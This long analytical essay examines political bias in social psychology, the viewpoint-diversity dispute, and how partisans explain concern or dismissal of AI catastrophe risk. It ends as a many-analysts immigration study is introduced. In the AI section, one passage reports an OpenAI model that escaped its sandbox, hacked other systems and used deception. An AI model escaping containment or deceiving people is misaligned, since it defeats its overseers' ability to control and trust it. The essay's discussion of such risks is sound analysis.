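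Crawford and colleagues asked whether conservatives opt out of social psychology because of its subject or because liberals have chosen its questions for decades. They also complained that many social scientists apply a double standard, accepting self-selection as the reason conservatives are scarce in the field but rejecting it as the reason women are scarce in engineering.

The psychologist Richard Nisbett agreed that conservatives face prejudice but doubted the best-known evidence for it. Inbar and Lammers's question about hiring asked how inclined respondents would be to prefer the liberal, with "not at all" as the lowest answer, so nobody could express a preference for the conservative. Nisbett asked 16 prominent social psychologists, none of them conservative as far as he knew. Thirteen said they would welcome more conservatives in the field. Given two otherwise equal candidates, seven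 would vote for the conservative, seven for the liberal, and two had no preference. Sixteen colleagues of one professor are a poor sample, but their answers do show that a one-sided scale can miss goodwill toward conservatives.

The comparison with the army is a better reply to the charge that political uniformity is unfair than to the charge that it leads to error. The politics of colonels would matter too if the public had only colonels to tell it whether a war was worth fighting.

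### Whether the evidence explains the imbalance

Perhaps some views are rare among scientists because they are wrong. Hans-Rüdiger Pfister and Gisela Böhm, who study judgment and decision-making, asked whether evolutionary biologists should work with believers in intelligent design in the hope of finding a truer theory between the two positions. Ross applied the point to climate change, where he thought the evidence justified treating the two sides unequally. On this view, balancing a field by party would bring back errors that the field had already eliminated.

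Beit-Hallahmi went further and linked academic distinction to nonconformity in both religion and politics. In one survey, only 7 percent of the natural scientists in the US National Academy of Sciences believed in a personal God. In a 2005 study of Californian universities, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 8.7 to 1 at Berkeley and 4.2 to 1 at Caltech, while less prestigious institutions had more Republicans. But scientists decide which of their colleagues become eminent, so if they favour people like themselves, eminence is not an independent measure of who is right.

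Richard Redding, a psychologist and legal scholar, called the general claim circular and cited evidence that liberals and conservatives are about equally intelligent and equally biased when they evaluate research. Crawford and colleagues added that they wanted more people who were not liberals, including moderates, libertarians and people with no politics, and had never asked for creationists.

Redding is right about the claim in its broadest form. If scientists are liberal because liberal ideas are correct, and the proof that the ideas are correct is that scientists hold them, the argument is circular. The claim is not circular when it concerns a particular statement that an opponent can check, such as the age of a rock. Redding's evidence about ability doesn't refute this narrower version, because two equally clever groups can still disagree on a question and one of them can be wrong.

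Timing is one kind of evidence that could help distinguish selection by evidence from selection by politics. If research turned scientists into liberals, they should move left after learning it. But the undergraduate survey found the difference in career plans before college, and Beit-Hallahmi himself wrote that political views settle in late adolescence. The findings of social psychology therefore cannot explain most of the field's leftward lean, though they may explain why social psychologists reject some specific claims.

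Comparing countries also helps show whether evidence explains scientists' opinions. Michal Bilewicz and colleagues surveyed 132 social psychologists in the United States, Britain, Poland and Hungary. All four groups leaned left on social issues such as religion and gender roles, but the Poles and Hungarians leaned right on economics. These psychologists work in the same discipline, so its evidence is unlikely to have settled their economic opinions. For climate change, the comparison supports evidence as the explanation. Ross noted that the link between conservatism and doubt about warming is largely American, which suggests that being conservative does not require doubting it.

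Disagreement within a discipline is also informative. In *Truth, Trust, and the Case for Viewpoint Diversity*, Horowitz and Jussim list results from surveys that Horowitz, a sociologist, ran with others. The table gives the percentage of each group who held each view.

| View | More left-wing group | Less left-wing group |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-city Black poverty has overwhelmingly structural causes | 72 (liberal sociologists) | 37 (moderate sociologists) |
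| Biological differences may partly explain why fewer women work in science and engineering | 7 (liberal sociologists) | 25 (moderate sociologists) |
| Corporate interests actively suppress renewable energy | 81 (liberal economists) | 27 (libertarian economists) |

Horowitz and Jussim infer that somebody's politics must be distorting the answers, since the answers cannot all be correct. This does not necessarily follow, because conclusions can also shape politics. A sociologist who concludes that poverty is structural, for example, has a reason to become more liberal. But when people with the same training divide by politics, the evidence has clearly not settled the question for them, so a lopsided vote within the field is a poor guide to which side the evidence favours. Agreement is more informative when a field's conservatives and liberals give the same answer, because politics cannot then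 explain it.

### Adding conservatives may only add bias

In *Political bias is tenacious*, Ditto, Wojcik and colleagues (2015) accepted that liberal bias can damage research but doubted that adding conservative psychologists would fix it. Their group had pooled more than 30 studies of how people evaluate political evidence and found bias on the left and right at "virtually identical levels". Expertise may not help, since in several studies the bias was greater among people who knew more or reasoned better. Conservative psychologists would therefore find the flaws in liberal research and miss those in their own. Ditto and colleagues predicted a divided literature, in which each side defends its own methods and disparages the other's. They also warned of an "equivalency bias", a habit of assuming, perhaps wrongly, that liberals and conservatives must have equal strengths and weaknesses.

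Jennifer Cole Wright, a psychologist who studies moral beliefs, worried that putting American liberals and conservatives in one department could make matters worse. Her research suggests that disagreement within a community can make people more tolerant, while disagreement between two close-knit communities often hardens both. Liberals and conservatives in America increasingly resemble two such communities.

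In reply, Crawford and colleagues said they regretted writing that opposed biases would "cancel out", and that they wanted enough non-liberals to act as a check. This version of the argument can still hold if both sides are equally biased, because it requires only that each side can spot the other's mistakes. But the side that made the mistakes might not accept the correction. Ditto and colleagues compared the problem with racial integration. Psychologists once hoped that contact alone would reduce prejudice, then learned that it does so only under certain conditions. Nobody had worked out the equivalent conditions for political opponents in science.

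### Variety in materials, theories and countries

Other commentators wanted more varied research methods rather than more politically varied researchers. Thomas Kessler and colleagues in Jena examined the claim that conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals. Tests of this claim have relied on things that disgust conservatives in particular, such as homosexuality. When Kessler's group also used things that might disgust liberals, such as pollution and animal farming, either side could appear more sensitive, depending on which items were included. They recommended that researchers vary their materials systematically or sample them from situations that people encounter. This remedy is easy to apply, and anyone can check whether a study has used it.

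Joshua Tybur and Carlos David Navarrete argued that a strong theory can serve the same purpose as political diversity. Evolutionary psychologists explain behaviour by its value to human ancestors, and critics often accuse them of serving the political right. Yet in a survey of doctoral students at six American universities, only 2 of 31 evolutionary psychologists were Republicans or libertarians, compared with 21 of 137 other psychologists. Their theory led them to hypotheses about sex differences and prejudice that few liberals would have proposed. This is good evidence that a politically uniform group can reach unwelcome conclusions, although a shared theory can also lead its members to make the same mistakes.

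Research from other countries might expose assumptions that Americans of both parties share. Bilewicz and colleagues observed that Western social psychologists often study faults associated with the right, such as ethnic prejudice. East European social psychologists study complaining, feelings of entitlement and belief in an unjust world, and tend to treat these as pathologies. To study racial bias, American psychologists developed the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words or pictures. Polish psychologists have used it to measure attitudes to company brands. Bilewicz and colleagues suggested that psychologists everywhere may be reacting against the views of low-status groups in their own societies. If so, recruiting well-off conservatives would leave that bias in place. Kevin Binning and David Sears thought social psychologists could find opponents in more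 conservative disciplines, such as economics, and gave ethnic and racial diversity a higher priority than political diversity.

Crawford and colleagues welcomed most of this but doubted it was enough, because people are bad at seeing their own biases. Somebody has to notice, for example, that a list of disgusting things leaves out pollution. Kessler's group managed this without recruiting conservatives, and so had Crawford in his own experiments. Crawford told Pacific Standard, in *Is a Liberal Bias Hurting Social Psychology?*, that bringing in diversity was important but that training liberals to leave their biases at the door was more important, which concedes a good deal to the critics.

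### Recruitment, disclosure and adversarial collaboration

Recruiting by viewpoint attracted the most opposition. Gelman and Gross knew of no systematic attempt to test whether politically mixed fields produce better research, and they objected to generalising from experiments on small groups to whole disciplines. Crawford and colleagues answered that social scientists often generalise this way, and that few would demand such proof before recruiting more women. Their answer may expose an inconsistency, but it provides no evidence that politically mixed fields produce better research.

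Shweder quoted a University of Chicago report that forbade considering political beliefs in academic appointments. Pfister and Böhm pointed out that selecting for political diversity requires someone to assess each candidate's politics, which invites abuse, and that people can change their politics, unlike their ethnicity. Crawford and colleagues said they had never called for quotas and wanted only encouragement and fair treatment. Clark McCauley, the conservative who had tested the accuracy of stereotypes, feared that encouragement would achieve little as long as liberals dominated hiring committees.

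Disclosing political views is difficult because the scientists whose disclosure matters most have the most to lose. Jim Everett, then at Oxford, was one of the few conservative graduate students in Inbar and Lammers's survey, and more than one professor had advised him to hide his politics. He described the problem as a social dilemma, because each conservative is safer keeping quiet even though everyone would gain if all of them disclosed. Researchers cannot arrange collaborations across political lines without knowing one another's politics. Everett concluded that the liberal majority had to make disclosure safe first. Even then, disclosure would only warn readers of possible bias, not show whether a particular result was wrong.

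The philosopher Bas van der Vossen argued that scholars of politics should avoid party work, campaign donations and advocacy, just as medical researchers should not take a salary from drug companies. The psychologist Roy Baumeister had even given up voting. He suspected that caring less about the outcome had reduced his bias, but admitted that he could not prove it. Crawford and colleagues shared the aim of disinterested inquiry but did not think researchers had to be apolitical.

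Adversarial collaboration lets opponents keep their opinions. Crawford and colleagues describe the method, which they credit to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in four steps:

1. Each side acknowledges the other's strongest points.
2. The two sides list exactly where they disagree.
3. Each side states, before seeing any data, what evidence would move it towards the other's position.
4. They agree on how to collect that evidence.

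The third step does most of the work, because it stops the losing side from discovering afterwards that the test was unfair.

Jordan Axt and colleagues completed such a study on implicit bias, the idea that people hold racial attitudes they may not report. Indirect measures, such as the implicit association test, try to detect these attitudes without asking about them. The team tested whether such measures predict discrimination by White Americans. According to Horowitz and Jussim, the team found no discrimination against Black people on any of four measures of behaviour. Asking people directly about their attitudes predicted their behaviour far better than the indirect measures. The indirect measures did add some predictive power, just enough to meet the team's minimum for practical importance. In their joint paper, the team reported "severe limits" to using them to predict how an individual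 will behave.

Horowitz and Jussim say the study refuted almost every strong claim about implicit bias that it tested. Jussim has long criticised those claims, however, and an effect at the threshold of importance is still an effect. The four behavioural measures also cannot show how often employers or police officers discriminate. Still, opponents had agreed on the threshold and put their names to the same result, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss.

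Two liberals with rival theories can do an adversarial collaboration, because it only requires people who disagree about the research question. It cannot help where nobody in a field doubts the accepted answer, or where nobody has thought to ask the question. If recruiting scientists with other political views worked, it might fill those gaps.

### Government demands for viewpoint diversity

In 2025 the US government tried to impose what Duarte and colleagues had proposed to encourage. On 11 April the Trump administration sent Harvard University a letter demanding that it hire an outside party to audit the viewpoints of its students, faculty, staff and leaders. Every department, field or teaching unit had to be "individually viewpoint diverse", and Harvard was to reform any that fell short, partly through hiring. Lisa Siraganian, a professor of comparative thought and literature at Johns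 Hopkins University, opened *Seven Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity* with this letter and noted that it never defined "viewpoint diversity". Her essay appeared that autumn in *Academe*, the magazine of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Minding the Campus' *Seven Theses for Viewpoint Diversity* (2025), a hostile reply, acknowledged that the essay was not official AAUP policy.

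Siraganian called efforts to promote intellectual diversity "anathema to academic freedom". According to Horowitz and Jussim, she traced the campaign to conservative activists, especially David Horowitz (not the sociologist Mark Horowitz), and described Heterodox Academy as a conservative body acting in bad faith. She argued that a call for diverse views has no stopping point, so biologists would have to teach that DNA has three strands and chemists to revive phlogiston, a substance early chemists thought burning released. She also argued that nobody had shown that ideological diversity helps the search for truth, and that experts in each programme protect that search best.

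Horowitz and Jussim, both members of Heterodox Academy, accept that the administration's demands resemble David Horowitz's "Academic Bill of Rights" of 2002. But they trace the idea of viewpoint diversity to much older sources, including John Stuart Mill and a 1978 Supreme Court decision. That decision let universities consider race in admissions on the grounds that a varied student body improves the exchange of ideas. They also cite an internal poll in which 17 percent of the academy's members called themselves progressive and 14 percent conservative. Public Discourse (2025) complained that Siraganian did not define viewpoint diversity either, although one of her theses is that it is incoherent.

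They answer the phlogiston argument by saying that only unsettled questions need a variety of views. They count a claim as settled when the evidence for it is so strong that doubting it would be perverse. This deals with phlogiston and flat-earthers, but it leaves open who decides what is perverse. If the experts decide, a politically uniform field could declare its own assumptions settled, and if politicians decide, a government could reopen any question it disliked.

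The two sides disagree less about the government's demands than their language suggests. Horowitz and Jussim oppose government-imposed hiring quotas and think they are probably illegal. RealClearWire's *Seven Faulty Theses Against Viewpoint Diversity* (2025) notes that prominent conservative supporters of viewpoint diversity also objected to the oversight of Harvard, citing free speech and limited government. Horowitz and Jussim also accept that some departments have good reason to focus on one method or theory, because like-minded colleagues often get more done. A university system can contain many such departments and still be diverse overall, but a rule that every unit must be diverse on its own would exclude them. The audit would also require Harvard to find out the opinions of everyone it employs, including the conservatives who Everett said were safer keeping quiet.

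## Political explanations of AI concern and of AI dismissal

In the argument over AI, people usually start with a belief they find strange and look for a political motive behind it, whereas the critics of social psychology started by counting its members' politics and then asked what harm the imbalance did. Some progressives trace the fear of extinction to utopians in Silicon Valley, while some free-market writers trace it to people who want the state to control technology. People who fear catastrophe attribute others' lack of fear to things like faith in markets, rivalry with China and dislike of technology companies. Each explanation may be true of some people and still give an outsider little evidence about the danger.

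### Believing in a risk and favouring a policy

The likelihood of an AI catastrophe is a separate question from what to do about it. Suppose two people both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. One thinks a licensing law would cut it to 4 percent. The other thinks the law would push development into a less careful country and raise it to 6 percent. They will vote differently on the law even though they agree about the size of the danger. Conversely, someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in three can both want companies to report accidents, because reporting takes little effort and is useful for other reasons.

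Political values mainly affect which policies people prefer. They influence how much a person minds taxes, monopolies or interference by officials, but they don't determine whether people can keep control of a machine. Politics can still influence estimates of the danger in two ways. Political views come with factual assumptions, such as that regulators usually fail or that companies usually cut corners. They also give people motives, since anyone who hates the proposed remedy has a reason to hope the danger is imaginary.

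People can want AI safety rules without believing in the most extreme danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the message-testing firm held with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026. Participants in the first round supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The measures included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, so these don't show how common such views are.

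### Gebru and Torres on the origins of concern

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, have the best-known progressive explanation of the fear of extinction. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion between them in 2023, gives it in their own words. They wanted to know why companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They found the same people in seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

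- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to enhance human beings radically;
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s;
- singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people;
- cosmism, which hopes to colonise space and re-engineer the universe;
- rationalism, which tries to make people reason better;
- effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety work;
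- longtermism, which holds that the value of present actions depends almost entirely on their effects in the far future.

Torres explains how these ideas lead to a fixation on AI. Many people in the movements are sympathetic to utilitarianism and want to maximise the total amount of value. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe, whereas 1.3 billion people are now in poverty by one broad measure. On those figures, nearly all the value at stake lies in the future. AGI then matters more than anything else, because it could make those future lives possible if it goes well and prevent them if it goes badly.

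Gebru calls the result a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it asks them to save humanity rather than to give up their wealth or treat their workers better. She also objects that it crowds out other concerns. She says that Google fired her for raising problems with language models, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, later told CNN that her concerns were minuscule compared with his. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, traces the values behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

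Libertarianism plays a smaller part in this account. Gebru recalls hearing that Peter Thiel, a libertarian investor, gave the keynote at an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. Most effective altruists lean left in surveys, so Thiel's appearance is better evidence of whom they associated with than of their politics.

The utilitarian part of the explanation accounts better for why people pay attention to AI risk than for how likely they think catastrophe is. If 10<sup>58</sup> lives are at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 10<sup>46</sup> expected lives, which outweighs any benefit to people alive today. Gebru remembers someone telling her that even a tiny chance of disaster was reason enough to work on AI. A person who reasons this way does not need to think catastrophe is likely, so the reasoning cannot explain why many people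 concerned about AI put the chance at 10 percent or more.

According to Torres, the movements divide into "doomers" and accelerationists, who share a vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Gebru calls the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse two sides of the same coin. But if people with the same values make opposite estimates, something other than those values must explain the difference. The label "TESCREAL" covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who wants an indefinite halt to research, and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to spread. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan reasonably asks whether the label is informative.

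The two schools do share the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is possible and may come soon. Their common outlook could lead both to be wrong about this. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, centres a newer version of the critique on this assumption, and complains that mainstream discussion treats conclusions drawn from cult-like beliefs as settled fact. However, the essay describes the expected machines as sentient, omniscient and omnipotent, and people concerned about AI need not assume that much. An AI system could escape human control even if it were not conscious and there was much it did not know.

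Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, are among the most prominent people who fear catastrophe, and Gebru accepts that neither belonged to these movements. She says that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, and she links Hinton's change to a former student who co-founded OpenAI. The idea may have spread this way, but people also learn good arguments from friends and students, so we can't tell from the contact alone whether Bengio adopted an ideology or was persuaded by a good argument.

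The charge that concern about catastrophe distracts from present harms does not depend on whether catastrophe is likely, because attention to one real problem can draw resources away from another. But present and future harms need not always compete for attention. The message that worked best in the Engagious groups began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children before moving to catastrophe. That is evidence about how to persuade a small audience, however, and Gebru's complaint also concerns how companies and funders spend their money.

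Torres's emphasis has changed since 2023. Torres's Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Torres calls the book propaganda for TESCREAL ideas, but also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to building superintelligence in the near future. According to an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, Torres argues that many Silicon Valley leaders want digital beings to replace biological humans, and calls this a preference for human extinction. Torres therefore does not treat extinction as too fanciful to discuss. Torres now disagrees with Yudkowsky as much about what kind of future people should want as about how dangerous AI is.

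### The accelerationist view of warnings

Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible and that slowing it is the greater danger. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) quotes Andreessen's statement that the spread of AI, "far from a risk that we should fear", is a moral obligation. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, and described American technological supremacy as a political issue as important as any other. People who believe this should be reluctant to slow AI down, because a delay would postpone its benefits. They would need to see a greater danger before accepting a delay, but their values do not reduce the danger itself.

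Other writers on the right explain why people give the warnings. Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* calls fear of AI a copy of "the climate template", in which campaigners announce a catastrophe ten years away, declare the science settled, and leave open only how much power to give the state. Its example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who has demanded a robot tax and a moratorium on new data centres. Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) argues that such panics lead to regulation that benefits elites rather than the public. In September 2026, President Trump also attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had said that everyone would be dead, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

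People who have often raised false alarms deserve less trust, but the argument works only if the people now warning about AI are the ones who raised them. Neither Hinton nor Yudkowsky became known for predicting an ice-free Arctic. Y2K and Covid are also poor examples of false alarms, because programmers fixed many of the Y2K date errors before they could do harm, and Covid killed millions.

The climate comparison will mostly persuade readers who already think the climate warnings were false, and campaigners also use it to support concern about AI. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI risk and calls himself a doomer, treats the film *Don't Look Up* as a warning about AI. In the film, people ignore astronomers who have seen a comet coming, a story that was originally about climate change.

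The free-market side also makes factual arguments, which do not depend on anyone's motives. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Chilson (2026) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares make an extraordinary claim, which requires extraordinary evidence, and that their book offers only a chain of thought experiments. The demand for evidence is fair, but how much is enough depends on how improbable the claim was to begin with, and the two sides disagree about that too.

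In August 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, declared that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, gives his four reasons:

1. The leading companies' models perform about equally well and keep overtaking each other, so no single system has improved itself and left the rest behind.
2. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, so power is not collecting in one place.
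3. General models leave room for start-ups to build specialised products, so many systems will share the work.
4. Models need people to supply context, prompt them and check their output, and they cannot set their own objectives.

An investor and a socialist could check these claims and get the same answer. The first claim counts against one AI becoming vastly more capable almost overnight, but it is less reassuring if several companies race and several systems escape control. The second claim has the same limitation, because nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it.

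The fourth claim was the most comforting, since people will not easily lose control of a system that cannot act without them, but it has proved the least accurate. By August 2026 the Engagious groups were hearing about an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and used deception. The episode became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. It showed a system acting outside the limits its makers had set, though it was far from a catastrophe.

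Accelerationists have also changed their position on AGI. Sacks called it overhyped in 2025, but Hale (2026), in *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, reports Andreessen's view that it has already arrived. If Andreessen is right, he can point out that humanity has survived AGI, but his allies can no longer dismiss people concerned about AI for worrying about a machine that might never exist, although superintelligence would still be a further step.

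Sacks has changed his advice more than his assessment of the danger. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, quotes him as saying "I think this is becoming a panic." By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, were calling for slower frontier AI development. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He opposed an official approval process and the companies' request for antitrust relief, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He preferred product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker.

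His reply may have been partly a taunt, but it was consistent, because a person can doubt the danger, accept a voluntary slowdown and oppose regulation. But the preference for liability does depend on an estimate of the danger. Lawsuits work when an accident leaves victims who can sue and a company that can pay. Extinction would leave neither, so liability could help prevent it only by making companies more careful about smaller accidents first.

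### Explaining why others are not worried

People concerned about AI use political explanations too. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a left-wing opinion article, blames Trump's refusal to regulate AI adequately on a nationalistic myth about a race. According to Bove's *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (2026), Sacks warned in January that pessimism could make America lose its lead, which gave critics some grounds for the charge. He was objecting to the effects of pessimism, but a pessimistic belief could be true even if it weakened a country.

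People can see China as a rival and still think AI is dangerous. A nationalist who expected superintelligence to destroy its makers would not want America to build it first, and would look for a way to stop every country from building it. Some conservative men in the Engagious groups reasoned roughly like this. They worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. But rivalry gives people a motive to underestimate the danger, because taking it seriously might mean giving up the race.

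People attached to markets face a similar temptation, but that doesn't settle the question. Sacks argues that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. That may be true of ordinary defects, since customers abandon products that fail. But a company would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a global disaster, so even a committed believer in markets can expect companies to spend too little on preventing one.

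People who distrust technology companies, many of them on the left, often suspect that warnings about AI serve the companies' interests. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this suspicion, in which companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are, to distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to obtain rules that exclude smaller competitors. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long worried about AI, calls all three clearly false.

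His evidence concerns who gives the warnings and when they started. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10 percent or more. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the dangers of AI in October 2013, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed and he did not work in the technology industry. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

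This is good evidence against a marketing plot, because Amodei had no product to sell in 2013 and Kokotajlo stood to lose money. It is much weaker evidence against Gebru and Torres, who claim that the ideology came before the companies. An early debate with Yudkowsky is what we would expect if they were right. Alexander also counts Hinton among the experts without ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak about the danger. The researchers' survey is more useful because most of its participants had no company affiliation, though it does not rule out the possibility that an idea had spread through the whole field.

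Distrust of technology companies can support concern about AI, because anyone who thinks these companies lie and put profit before safety has reason to expect them to mishandle a dangerous machine. But the same distrust makes the companies' warnings hard to believe. This was a problem for the first Engagious script, which cited warnings from Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

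For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, and participants no longer saw the future dangers as implausible scaremongering. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so it cannot attribute the whole improvement to the incident. Still, if the conservatives had doubted the danger only because they disliked regulation, a better example should have made little difference. After the second script, they grudgingly accepted regulation but still preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general.

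### Concern that crosses party lines

In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. By then Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. With the bill, Sanders had broadened his case against AI. The proposals that Dossier attacked in June concerned jobs and data centres, but a ban on superintelligence makes sense mainly as a defence against catastrophe.

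Republicans disagree among themselves about AI. Fortune reported in May 2026 that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, although much of his movement favoured regulation. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that in June Sacks attacked Sanders’ plan for the government to own shares in AI companies, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea. Steve Bannon has joined Sanders in warning of catastrophe.

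Members of this alliance fear different things. Toscano and Stone quote Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, as saying that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and helps to install a rich and powerful elite. Their report, published by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes barring states from regulating AI, focuses on chatbots that befriend children, parents' worries about their children's careers, and companies' legal responsibility for harm. They also asked voters about an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant, but only as one of five cases in which a company might have to pay. Someone could share all these worries and still consider the idea of human extinction absurd.

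The left and the right therefore agree more widely about policy than about catastrophe. Their agreement about catastrophe is harder to explain by party loyalty, since Sanders and Bannon oppose each other on so much else. It could still have a political cause. Sanders, Bannon and Hawley are all populists who distrust wealthy technology companies, and that distrust makes it easier to believe that the companies are building something terrible. An outsider who checks only party labels could wrongly conclude that people with nothing in common had reached the same view.

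The cross-party alliance weakens the simplest accelerationist explanation, that concern about AI comes from a wish for a larger state. This explanation fits Sanders reasonably well, since he wants a new federal department, but it poorly fits the conservatives in the Engagious groups, who distrusted bureaucracy and accepted rules only after hearing about the dangers.

### Opposite politics for the same people

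Progressive critics and accelerationists sometimes assign opposite politics to the same people, and Anthropic is the clearest case. Gebru's description places it among the beneficiaries of unrestrained capitalism. She presents it as a company that grew out of effective altruism, took hundreds of millions of dollars from the movement's billionaires, and belongs to a group of rich utopians who neglect workers and minorities. Sacks's description places it among the people trying to restrain capitalism. He presents it as a would-be member of a cartel that wants government approval to replace the discipline of the market.

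One reason is that effective altruists have mixed politics. They mostly lean left, but many like free trade, markets and the policies that economists recommend. A socialist notices their support for markets, while a libertarian notices their proposals for regulation. The technology founders surveyed in 2017 had a similar mix of views, resembling Democrats on taxes and Republicans on labour.

The two sets of critics also agree more than their language suggests about who would gain. Gebru thinks talk of safety helps a few companies centralise power, Strom thinks regulation benefits elites, and Sacks fears a cartel. A badly written law could confirm both sets of suspicions by entrenching the largest companies and enlarging the government. But the possible effects of a law don't explain why anyone came to believe in AI catastrophe, and people who would gain from a policy may sincerely believe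 in the danger it addresses.

Critics can attribute the same warning to devotion to billionaires or to devotion to the state, so the fact that either explanation comes easily to mind is no evidence for it. A useful explanation has to predict something. If a wish for state control drives concern, people who favour regulation in other fields should be more worried about AI than people who oppose it, even when both know the same facts. If the TESCREAL movements drive concern, it should be much rarer among researchers who have had no contact with them. Both predictions are hard to test because contact and knowledge often go together.

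The contradiction also makes it hard to correct for bias. A utopian outlook might lead people to exaggerate what AI will be able to do, and a preference for more government might lead them to exaggerate how much protection the public needs. Investors in AI are tempted to understate that need. To adjust for a group's politics, an outsider has to know which of these influences is present and how strong it is, and the rival accounts contradict each other on both points.

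### Why a political origin does not make a belief false

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. Suppose a man's hatred of a factory's owner leads him to believe the factory is poisoning the river. His hatred isn't evidence of poison, but the river may still be poisoned, and his neighbours would have to test the water to find out.

The origin of a belief matters when it shows that someone would have believed the same thing whatever the facts were. If a man would accuse a factory owner of poisoning the river even when the water was clean, his accusation is not evidence that the water is poisoned. Discovering this about him still gives his neighbours no reason to think the water is safe. How far this applies to a group depends on how many of its members formed their beliefs this way and whether any of them checked the facts.

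Parts of the dispute over AI risk can be checked, even though nobody can measure an AI catastrophe in advance, which makes arguments about motives tempting. Sacks claimed that models needed constant human direction, and whether that was true doesn't depend on his politics. Yudkowsky claims that nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would leave humanity alive, and engineers can check this by looking for a method that works, whether or not he is a utopian.

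Torres's change of mind shows how easily anyone could use the fallacy. Torres left longtermism partly after reading scholars who were not white men, and partly after studying the philosophical arguments about future people. A hostile effective altruist could call the first reason political and ignore everything Torres has written since, but that would leave the arguments about future people unanswered.

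## Do researchers' politics change their results? The dispute over 71 teams

If politics affects research findings, researchers with opposite politics should get different answers from the same data. A many-analysts study can test this by giving many teams the same question and dataset, so that differences between their results come from the analysts' choices. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reported that teams who favoured immigration reached more favourable conclusions about its effects than teams who opposed it. Within months, two Munich sociologists argued that the finding depended on how the analysis treated four of the 71 teams.

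### One question, 1,253 answers

George Borjas, an economist at Harvard, and Nate Breznau reanalysed an experiment that Breznau had helped to run (*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues, 2022). Breznau and his colleagues had asked teams of one to three researchers whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care, pensions and unemployment benefits. Some earlier studies had found that it lowers support, some that it raises support, and others that it makes no difference.

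Before the teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher or more relaxed. Nobody chose the strictest of the seven answers, and 7.7 percent chose one of the next two. Nearly half chose one of the two most relaxed.

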